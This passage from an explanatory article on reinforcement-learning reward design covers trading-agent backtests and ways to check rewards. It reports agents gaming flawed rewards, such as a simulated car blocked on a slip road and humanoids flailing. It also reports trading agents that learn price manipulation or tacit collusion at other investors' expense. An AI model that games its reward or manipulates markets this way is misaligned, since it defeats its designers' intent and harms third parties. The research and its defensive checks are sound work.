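| Dividing a portfolio | PPO | 31% | 28% |
| Dividing a portfolio | TD3 | 26% | 32% |

*A fund that held the index's shares in equal amounts returned 19 per cent.*

In the portfolio task, TD3 had the lowest return of the five algorithms with the flat fee and the highest with the impact model. A team comparing algorithms with a flat fee could easily choose the wrong one. The cost model also changed how much the agents traded. Before Abbade and Costa tuned its settings, the share-trading TD3 agent traded 19 per cent of its portfolio a day with the flat fee and 1 per cent with the impact model.

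Realistic trading costs do not necessarily teach agents restraint, because the impact model can charge less than the flat fee. Suppose an order makes up 0.2 per cent of a day's volume in a stock with a daily volatility of 2 per cent. The size-related charge is then 0.004 per cent times a coefficient, which would have to be above 12 for the order to cost as much as the flat fee. Many of the tuned agents' orders were about this size. When PPO switched to the impact model in the share-trading task, its costs fell by 55 per cent, but its daily turnover fell only from 1.3 to 1.1 per cent. Most of the saving therefore probably came from lower charges rather than less trading.

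Abbade and Costa ran one backtest for each combination of settings, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the changes in ranking. They also don't report how an agent trained with flat fees performs under realistic costs, which is the situation a careless fund would face.

### Past prices and future prices

In a third task, the agents could borrow money and bet on falling prices. Two of the four algorithms, A2C and PPO, beat the index fund on the training data, but all four trailed it in the test. With the flat fee, A2C earned 13 per cent a year in training and 5.5 per cent in the test. As PPO trained longer, its return on the training prices rose slightly while its return on new prices fell.

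This is overfitting. The agent has learned chance patterns in the training prices that won't recur, so its training reward can rise while its performance on new prices gets worse. The reverse also happened in the portfolio task, where the tuned TD3 agent's training return gradually fell while its test return improved.

A designer can also overfit by trying many rewards and keeping the best. Over a single year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a designer tests 100 independent strategies of this kind, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average, which would look excellent to an investor.

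Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, tested how extra reward terms affect an agent that trades euros against dollars. The agent used hourly prices from 2022 to 2024 and could take positions worth up to 30 times its own money. The full reward has 11 terms:

- profit after costs, with a weight of 1
- a bonus for holding a profitable position (0.03)
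- penalties for volatility (0.01), drawdown (0.05), trading costs (0.10) and frequent trading (0.02)
- penalties for adding to a winning position (0.05), adding to a losing one (0.12) and using too much borrowed money (0.05)
- penalties for forced liquidation (2.0) and for attempting a forbidden trade (0.10).

As with the robots' rewards, each term's effect depends on its size as well as its weight. An hourly profit of 0.1 per cent adds only 0.001 to the reward. The program also limits the total reward at each step to between −1 and 1, so if a forced liquidation counts as −1 before weighting, a weight of 2 has almost the same effect as a weight of 1.

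Saidd trained seven versions of the agent, starting with profit alone and switching on more terms in stages.

| Version | Return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (profit only) | 27.8% | 0.41 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 0.24 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 0.64 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 43.2% | 0.69 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 0.59 | 4.1% |
| 6 | 24.6% | 0.41 | 7.7% |
| 7 (all 11 terms) | 57.1% | 0.77 | 2.3% |

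The full reward did best, but some of the additions made results worse. Version 2 earned less than half as much as the profit-only reward, and version 6 lost most of what the earlier additions had gained. A designer who stopped at either point might have decided that penalties were harmful.

Saidd attributes the pattern to interactions between the terms. That is plausible, but the study used one random seed, so each row is a single training run, and another seed might rank the versions differently. In a separate experiment with the same algorithm and currency pair, and apparently the same range of actions, an agent returned 13 per cent. The paper lists the exact terms only for the first and last versions, so it is hard to trace a drop to a particular penalty.

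All these returns were measured on the same prices the agents trained on. Saidd had another 5,000 hours of prices, from 2025, but deliberately left them out of the experiments and makes no claim about performance on new data. The 57 per cent return shows how well an agent fitted three years of prices and is not evidence of future profit.

### How long a live trial has to last

A designer can test the agent on new prices by letting it trade live with a small amount of money. This avoids the errors of a backtest, but it takes a long time to tell skill from luck. Suppose an agent has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which most funds would be happy with, and its returns roughly follow a bell curve.

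| Length of trial | Chance that the skilled agent loses money | Chance that an agent with no skill makes money |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 39% | 50% |
| One year | 16% | 50% |
| Four years | 2% | 50% |

A contest between agents, such as trading programs built on different language models, is even harder to interpret because one of them has to win. If six agents with no skill trade independently for a month, each with a monthly volatility of 10 per cent, the winner will be up about 13 per cent on average. If all six take twice the risk, the winner's average gain rises to about 25 per cent. Ranking agents by profit therefore rewards large bets, and the winner may be a poor choice for anyone who has to keep the money invested.

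### A correct reward and a failed learner

When an agent trades badly, the designer may suspect the reward, the simulator, the data or the learning algorithm. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) isolated the learning algorithm by using a game for which mathematicians had already worked out the best action in every situation. The agent trains and plays under the same rules, so there is no gap between simulator and market or between past and future.

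The agent is a broker with one client who has private information about where the price is heading and others who trade at random. Their orders leave the broker with shares to sell or buy back in the open market. Like an execution agent, the broker must weigh the cost of trading quickly against the risk of waiting. At each of 5,000 steps, it chooses a trading speed between −100 and 100. Wong and Campajola derived a reward whose expected sum equals, up to a constant, the broker's expected final wealth minus a penalty for leftover shares. They checked the derivation numerically and confirmed that dividing time into steps introduced almost no error.

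They trained PPO five times, for four million steps each time. Without the random clients, a simple network came fairly close to the known solution, with a typical error of 5.5 in its trading speed. The error grew to about 20 when the clients were included. In that setting, the known solution earned an average payoff of 0.13, while the trained agents averaged −7.06. A network with memory did worse, averaging −39.19.

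The broker's reward passed the important test, because it gave the known solution a much higher score than the trained policies. The broker therefore needed better training, and changing its goal would not have helped. The bicycle's reward failed the same test, because riding in circles earned more than reaching the goal would have, so better training would only have made the bicycle circle more reliably.

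To find the cause, Wong and Campajola first trained the same kind of network to copy the correct actions directly, and its error fell to about 2. The network could therefore represent a good policy, although they ran this test only in the easier game without random clients.

PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Wong and Campajola used the critic to compare pairs of actions 20 units apart, and checked the results against simulations of the rest of the game. The critic's estimates favoured the better action in 51.7 per cent of 120 comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. The estimates broadly distinguished good situations from bad ones, but were almost no help in choosing the next action.

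Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged, but in one experiment it lowered the average payoff from about −6 to −35. A second experiment used potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, calculated from the known solution. This makes the expected reward at each step highest for the correct action, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. The average payoff rose by 1.57, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, so the improvement may have been due to chance. Shaping also made the rewards about 75 per cent more variable from step to step, which may have cancelled out much of its benefit.

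Real markets have no known solution to compare with, but a designer can still calculate the reward a simple hand-written rule would earn. If the rule earns more than the trained agent, the learning has failed, whether or not the reward is also flawed.

### Learning to push up a price

If the learner works well and the simulator responds to its trades, the agent can learn to make money by moving the price. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested this in a simulated market for one stock.

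The market contained 900 ordinary traders. Each formed a forecast from the stock's fundamental value, its recent trend and random noise. Mizuta then added a trader whose behaviour came from a genetic algorithm, which breeds candidates much as Sims bred his simulated creatures. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, and each action was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm scored 10,000 candidates by profit in each of 1,500 generations, which took 15 million runs of the market.

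The winning candidate bought heavily at the start and pushed the price up. Trend-followers then bought because the price had been rising, and their buying pushed it up further after the candidate had largely stopped. The candidate then sold its shares to them at the higher price. Nobody had programmed this strategy, which is a kind of manipulation that many countries prohibit.

Mizuta repeated the search with the same prices held fixed, as in a backtest. This time the best candidate mostly bought shares when they were priced below their fundamental value. It could not learn to manipulate prices because its trades did not affect them. A simulator in which trades move prices is more realistic, but it also lets the agent learn profitable ways to distort the market.

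The experiment shows that manipulation is possible under a profit reward, but not how likely it is. Mizuta ran the search only once. Every candidate faced the same sequence of random events, so the winning list of trades was fitted to one market, and Mizuta did not test it on another. The ordinary traders were also easy to exploit. Their weights on the trend ranged from 0 to 100, while their weights on fundamental value ranged from 0 to 1, so most of them would follow almost any price rise. Real traders might sell sooner, and a real exchange might notice the manipulation.

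### Collusion without communication

Profit-seeking agents can also gain by competing less with each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated two speculators who know what an asset is worth before the rest of the market does. The more they buy, the closer the price moves to that value and the less they earn on each unit.

As a simplified example, suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit bought raises the price by $1.

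| Units bought by A and B | Rise in price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 and 3 | $7 | $20 | $15 |

Buying 4 units each is the competitive outcome, or Nash equilibrium, because neither speculator can gain by changing its own order alone. Both would earn more as a cartel buying 3 each, but either could then make an extra $2 by switching to 4. The cartel can survive if the other speculator responds by buying 4 for a while. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, one round of this punishment costs the cheat $1.90, slightly less than the gain. Two rounds cost about $3.70, which makes cheating unprofitable.

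In the simulations, each speculator used tabular Q-learning to choose among 15 possible orders. Its reward was its own trading profit. It could see the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but not the other speculator's orders, and the two had no way to communicate. Other investors traded at random or based only on price, and a market maker set the price.

When there was little random trading and many investors responded only to price, the agents' profits settled about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. On average over 1,000 simulations, this was about 10 per cent above the competitive profit. In the example above, it would mean earning $17.50 instead of $16.

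Dou and colleagues tested whether the threat of punishment kept profits high. When they forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for one period, it made a larger profit, but both speculators traded aggressively in the next period, which lowered both their profits. The punishment continued more weakly for another period. When the researchers removed the previous price from the speculators' inputs, the extra profit disappeared, because neither could detect that the other had cheated.

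When there was a lot of random trading, the agents still earned more than the competitive profit, but they did not punish each other. Large orders sometimes lost heavily by bad luck, and an agent then rated them as terrible and stopped trying them. When large orders were lucky, the agent kept repeating them and so eventually corrected its overestimates. This biased the agents towards small orders, which happened to benefit both of them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the punishment strategy.

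In an earlier 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues report that when the agents used punishment, their extra profit came mainly at the expense of investors who respond only to price. When the agents relied on the learning bias, it came mainly at the expense of random traders. In both cases, prices carried less information about what the asset was worth, and trading became more costly for others. A reward that counts only the agent's own profit includes none of these effects.

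### How realistic the collusion is

The speculators needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle into a stable strategy. At one trade per second during normal American trading hours, that would take between 3.4 and about 8,500 years. In slides about the paper, also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Hao Yang (2025) asks whether anyone would train a trading program for that long, and whether enough data exist to do so. Yang also points out that market conditions would probably change in the meantime.

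The two speculators also used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues describe the work as a qualitative proof of concept and argue that similar programs can be common in practice, because firms build on the same underlying models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises a related concern that agents running the same large language model may make the same mistakes. But a fund with a better algorithm would have a reason to use it against slower rivals. Dou and colleagues reply that nobody would want to start a race that left every speculator with little profit, though this seems too optimistic about the restraint of hedge funds.

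Newer algorithms may weaken the objection about training time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which studies the pricing of ordinary products, attributes slow learning to the need to estimate a separate value for every action in every situation. It uses soft actor-critic, a newer algorithm, to overcome this.

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) gives more direct evidence, from agents that sell large blocks of shares. Two agents each have to sell 100 shares in ten periods, and each is rewarded for keeping its own costs down. Every sale lowers the price for both. If both sell at a steady pace, each loses $13 on an order worth $1,000. But each has an incentive to sell early, before the other pushes the price down, and when both do this, both lose more.

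Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of agents with PPO. All ten pairs sold more slowly than in the competitive equilibrium and had lower costs, but none did as well as they would have by selling steadily. They then forced one agent in each pair to make a different first trade, taken from a schedule that would have been profitable if the other agent had not reacted. In every pair, the other agent sold faster over the next few periods, which cost the first agent more than it could have gained.

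Each pair trained for 40,000 episodes of ten steps, or 400,000 steps, far fewer than the 20 million periods that Q-learning needed. At one episode per trading day, training would still take about 159 years, so the agents would have to learn in a simulator before they traded. The simulated price also had almost no random movement, so an agent could detect its rival's trades from the price much more easily than in a real market.

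Memory seems to matter here too. In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), agents that saw the current price but no history stayed close to the competitive outcome. When agents could also see recent prices and their own past trades, costs below the competitive level became much more common and lasted longer.

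Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" Dou and colleagues define collusion as behavior in which agents earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Brown has a fair point about the ordinary meaning of the word, and perhaps about legal guilt. But the label doesn't change how much the investors on the other side of these trades lose.

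### Changing what the agent can learn

A designer could discourage manipulation by subtracting points whenever the agent moves the price, or by forbidding it to buy and sell the same stock within a short period. The penalty would also apply to ordinary large purchases, and the ban would prevent the agent from quickly correcting a mistake.

Collusion is harder to remove because no single trade looks wrong. Removing the previous price from the inputs stopped collusion in one of the simulated markets, but would not correct the bias towards small orders, and most trading strategies need past prices. Koulouris and Campajola describe another method, CURB. It penalises an agent for changing its behaviour in response to past events and trains it on invented cases in which a rival's deviation goes unpunished. In simulated product markets, CURB reduced both collusion and retaliation.

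A fund has little reason to use such a method, because it would lower the fund's own profit. Regulators have a reason, but Dou and colleagues explain that American antitrust enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent, and these agents show neither. Mizuta cites a similar gap in the rules on manipulation, where American law may hold nobody responsible if a trading program manipulates a market without its builder intending it.

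## Checking a reward before relying on it

Collusion appears only after agents have trained together, but a designer can find many simpler faults in a reward with pencil and paper. Few designers work that way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), whose survey the Eureka team cited, surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

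### How experts go wrong

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, write a reward for Hungry-Thirsty, a task in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Each participant had an hour to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. The performance measure was the number of steps the agent spent without hunger.

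The researchers then calculated the best policy for each reward and checked whether it kept hunger away as well as possible. This tests the reward alone, because the result doesn't depend on how well any agent learned. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed, but only 47 per cent passed with food and water in opposite corners.

The main error was to treat the reward as a grade for each state. Most of the experts (83 per cent) reasoned about which states were better, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranks the states sensibly, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water for ever.

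A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water and thirst returns after 10 steps. A trip to the food earns 9 × 0.3 on the way there, 1 for a single meal and 9 × −1 on the thirsty walk back, a total of −5.3. An agent that never eats and waits at the water does better, because it gets 0.3 ten times and −1 once before it drinks again, a total of 2.

Knowing about the problem did not always prevent it. Another participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for that state. The reward function failed when the food and water were far apart.

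### Rewards that fit only one learner

A reward can define the right task and still work only with the algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry-Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward produced about 13,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.99 and about 94,000 at γ = 0.8, out of 400,000 training steps.

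Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Of six comparisons between pairs of algorithms, only one gave a correlation above 0.2.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. One tried a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger when the researchers trained a standard algorithm on it, then submitted another that gave about 1,000.

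The 68 per cent figure may overstate how often participants overfit. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if any earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with any of three standard algorithms, so each participant had several chances to fail. They also ignored the algorithm settings the participant had chosen, and the submitted reward may have been the best one for those settings. The near-zero correlations are stronger evidence, although they too come from a single small task.

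In Booth and colleagues' study, 97 per cent of participants added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry. The researchers recommend defining two rewards, one to state the problem and one to serve as a setting of the learning algorithm. A team that changes its algorithm can then retune the second reward without changing the first.

### Ranking a few runs by hand

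*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for faults in a reward, most of which need no training, and applies them to 19 papers about self-driving cars. The simplest and most useful check is to describe two runs that everybody would rank the same way, add up the rewards for each, and see whether the totals give the same ranking.

One check compares the reward for two runs, a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination and a car that stays parked. Knox's teaching slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example in which the reward is 1 point for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. Four stretches followed by a crash return 3, and staying parked returns 0, so the reward ranks the crash higher. Nine of the papers gave enough detail for this comparison, and seven of their rewards also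 ranked the crash higher.

For a walking robot, the equivalent comparison is between standing still and a walk that ends in a fall halfway. Under the four-term humanoid reward, standing still earns more than such a walk at 1 metre per second without discounting, but the walk earns more with γ at 0.99. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting in their comparisons, but a designer should check both with and without it, because the agent trains on the discounted total.

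### Calculating the acceptable risk

A reward that ranks these runs correctly may still make a dangerous gamble worthwhile. To check, the designer adds a third run in which everything goes well, then calculates the chance of failure at which trying and staying put have the same expected reward.

Suppose a completed walk returns 10, a fall returns −50 and staying put returns 0. If the chance of a fall is q, attempting the walk has an expected return of

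10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q.

The expected return is positive whenever q, the chance of falling, is below one in six. At 10 per cent it is 4, so an agent that maximises return will walk, even though most people would rather the robot stayed where it was.

| Return for a fall | Break-even chance of falling | Completed walks per fall |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1 in 6 | 5 |
| −90 | 1 in 10 | 9 |
| −990 | 1 in 100 | 99 |
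| −9,990 | 1 in 1,000 | 999 |

*A completed walk returns 10 and staying put returns 0.*

The designer can show the last column to a client, who will know whether one fall in every six attempts is acceptable but is unlikely to have an opinion about −50 points. If each walk is 20 metres long and a fall happens halfway on average, the robot covers 110 metres per fall, made up of five completed walks and half of a sixth.

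Knox and colleagues converted the driving rewards into kilometres per collision in the same way and compared the results with accident statistics. Even the strictest of the nine rewards made driving worthwhile for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

Some designers would object that a realistic penalty stops an agent from learning, because a beginner falls so often that it does best by not moving. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the agent improves, which makes the leniency a temporary form of shaping. This seems right, provided the designer knows the true value and the penalty reaches it.

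Other parts of the code can change the break-even point. Some training programs limit every reward to between −1 and 1. If the 10 and the −50 each arrive in a single step, they become 1 and −1, and the robot should now walk at any risk below one in two.

For a trading agent, staying put means holding cash. Consider a strategy that either gains 10 per cent or loses half the account. With plain profit as the reward, the arithmetic is the same as for the robot, so the break-even chance of the loss is one in six. With the log return, the gain counts as 0.095 and the loss as −0.693, so the break-even chance falls to about 12 per cent. A client who would refuse the strategy at a 5 per cent chance of the loss needs a more cautious reward than either of these.

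### Loops, hints and missing terms

A designer should next check whether the agent can keep collecting rewards without getting anywhere, as the agent riding the bicycle did. The designer can test for this by adding up the rewards along any path that brings the agent back to where it started. If the total is positive, the agent can gain more reward by repeating the path.

Such loops are harder to see in trading. Suppose the reward counts profits and losses only when the agent closes a position. The agent can buy 100 shares of a company and short another 100. When the price moves by a dollar in either direction, the agent closes the position that gained, collects a reward of 100 and leaves the losing position open. Its account has gained nothing, and the agent can open another pair.

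Some loopholes become apparent only after training. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded run that contains the unwanted behaviour, editing out that behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and calculating the return of both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward is probably encouraging the behaviour. If the edited version scores higher, the agent may simply not have learned well enough.

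Knox and colleagues treat several other signs as warnings. A reward may omit something that matters, as when a driving reward has no term for comfort and so does not penalise violent braking. It may also count the same thing twice. Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car, and a trading reward may deduct fees from the account and then penalise turnover as well. An incomplete description is another warning. Only one of the ten papers they studied most closely fully stated its reward, discount factor, termination rule and time step.

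Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, which adds hints to the reward, such as a bonus for keeping a car in the middle of its lane. The team studied eight of these most closely, and none of the eight separated the hints from the true reward. Knox advises keeping two reward functions, one with the hints and one without, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true one falls, the hints are causing the problem.

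He also recommends a true reward whose total is easy to interpret. If the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the undiscounted return is minus the time taken. If it receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. A total of 3,000 points under the four-term humanoid reward is much harder to judge.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. The first is tuning a separate shaping reward, and the second is when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what good performance is. The second case includes adding a penalty for sliding feet after seeing a robot slide, but not adjusting the weights until one algorithm's score improves.

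### Putting a number on agreement

Checking runs one pair at a time can show that a reward is wrong, but not whether a revision is better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, or gambles between runs, and the program ranks the same set by expected return. For every pair, it checks whether the two rankings agree:

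score = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that are tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for opposite rankings.

In the robot example, the returns are 10 for a completed walk, 0 for staying put and −50 for a fall. Suppose there is also a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a completed walk and a 10 per cent chance of a fall. A person ranks the four options, from best to worst, as walk, stay put, gamble, fall. Under the reward, the gamble is worth 4, so it ranks above staying put. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the designer lowers the return for a fall to −100, the gamble is worth −1 and the score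 rises to 1.

That perfect score covers only the four options in the list. With a fall at −100, the reward favours taking the risk whenever the chance of a fall is below one in 11. That includes a 5 per cent risk, which the person may object to as well. The paper therefore recommends ranking runs that differ as much as possible, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 runs correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200. A humanoid can fail in many more ways than an agent on a grid of 16 squares, so checking its reward probably takes more than 12 runs.

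Changes to the reward that make no difference to the task don't affect the score. Doubling every reward leaves it the same, and so does potential-based shaping, as long as the runs start from the same state or the same mix of states.

Eleven practitioners tested the score by choosing between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. When they saw only the rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 runs, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. With the score as well, they picked it 93 per cent of the time, and adding a chart of the two rankings raised this to 95 per cent. They also found the work less demanding with this help. But the expert's ranking was actually taken from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no mistakes and nobody had to spend time producing it.

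*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which another 11 practitioners chose all eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation where a spacecraft has to land between two flags. This time a person had compared the video clips. All 11 could see which clip in each pair their reward scored higher, but only six saw the overall score. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other five.

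The groups were very small. The 20 per cent average has a standard error of 20 points, so in a group of five, one reward must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. A second successful reward would have doubled the average. Participants who saw the score also did only slightly less work, changing their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore let a program find the weights. An agreement score moves in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, so they replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

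score ≈ average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs in a pair, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the curve rises. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so a pair that the reward ranks badly wrong has little further influence. Under the usual formula for learning from comparisons, such pairs keep a strong influence, even when the person made a mistake.

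In Lunar Lander, rewards learned this way produced landings on the pad in 70 per cent of attempts, compared with 50 per cent for the usual formula, though the difference could be due to chance. The standard hand-written reward produced them in 100 per cent. In Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, agents trained with the two learning methods scored 1,011 and 991, while agents trained on the task's own reward scored 2,540. Agreement with people's comparisons was not enough for a learned reward to match a good hand-written one.

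Soft-TAC did better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. It learned a large weight for progress along the track when the comparisons favoured faster laps, and the resulting agents averaged about 271 seconds a lap, against 276 with the default reward. It learned separate rewards for aggressive and timid driving from other comparisons.

### What a proxy can guarantee

Suppose a reward passes every check. It is still a proxy, and the designer would like to know whether raising it can ever make matters worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer. They write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains π and π′ with

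J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because it never reverses the owner's ranking even though it ignores the kitchen.

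This safety is lost if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half the time, and another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy gives 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second, while the owner gives them 0.5 and 1. The proxy and the owner's reward are now a hackable pair, because they rank the two policies in opposite order.

The main theorem generalises this. If the set contains every policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and small changes to a policy can adjust these frequencies in every direction. Unless the two reward functions agree about all those directions, some small change raises one return and lowers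 the other. Restricting the set to policies that score near the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes are still possible within it. A useful unhackable proxy is guaranteed to exist only if the set of policies is finite.

A designer therefore can't prove a simplified reward safe in this strict sense, but that doesn't mean every simplified reward will fail. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, not that training will produce it. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which training is unlikely to reach. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability doesn't indicate whether the trained policy will be beneficial or harmful.

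*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of reward hacking that is easier to use. It starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that, under its theorem's assumptions, its method of correcting a proxy avoids reward hacking in this sense.

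A designer can apply the same idea with a simple hand-written controller or trading rule as the base policy, and the performance measure in place of the true reward:

| Trained agent compared with the simple rule | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Higher reward, better performance | None found |
| Higher reward, worse performance | The reward or the simulator |
| Lower reward, worse performance | The learning, and perhaps the reward too |

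In the middle row, the remedy depends on what the agent is exploiting. Dharna and colleagues say that a flawed reward needs rewriting, while an environment with a bug or a missing rule needs repair, though they admit the boundary between the two is fuzzy. For example, rewriting the score for the swimming creatures that Sims bred would have left the simulator's errors in place.

### Stronger agents and sudden drops

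A reward that works with a weak agent may fail with a strong one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, rules for controlling COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each flawed reward, then measured the results with another reward that represented the true goal.

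In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward but less of the true one. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly when the network passed a certain size and the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

The clearest case involved cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped the joining car on the slip road so that the cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down. Suppose ten cars travelling at 30 metres per second slow to 25 to let in an eleventh, which travels at 20. The average speed is then 24.5 metres per second. If the eleventh car stays stopped on the slip road, the average is higher, at 27.3, even though that car never completes its journey.

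In two of the other cases, whether the larger networks did worse depends more on whose goal counts. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because their true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. A better-insured patient might prefer the larger network. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse only because the true reward included the political damage from acting before people could see a threat.

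Early in training, the proxies mostly correlated well with the true rewards, and they usually still did at the end. A designer therefore can't rely on a high correlation in early runs. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported on had at least one task in which it correctly told a bad policy from an acceptable one less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

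These results are from 2022, the networks were small by current standards, and four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm at any size tested. In the 2026 BIRD study, humanoids still earned high scores by flailing, which shows that the gap between reward and intention remained, but the study compared methods of writing rewards, not weaker and stronger learners. Until somebody repeats the 2022 test at a larger scale, the sensible precaution is to rerun the checks whenever a team enlarges its network, trains for longer or gives the agent finer control, and to track the performance measure throughout training.

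### Treating the written reward as evidence

After all these checks, the agent still follows the final reward literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the agent should instead treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, so it provides little evidence of what they want in others.

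Their main assumption is that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × U).

U is the return, measured by the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. The number β represents the designer's skill. The agent starts with a probability for each possible intention, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that would explain why the designer wrote this reward.

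Suppose a designer trains a robot on dirt and grass, with −1 point per step, and forgets that it may meet lava. Because the training map contains no lava, the designer could have written the same reward whether they hated lava, liked it or didn't care. The robot should therefore remain uncertain about how the designer values lava. Suppose −10, 10 and 0 points per square of lava are equally likely. A direct route takes 5 steps, two of them across lava, and a detour takes 9.

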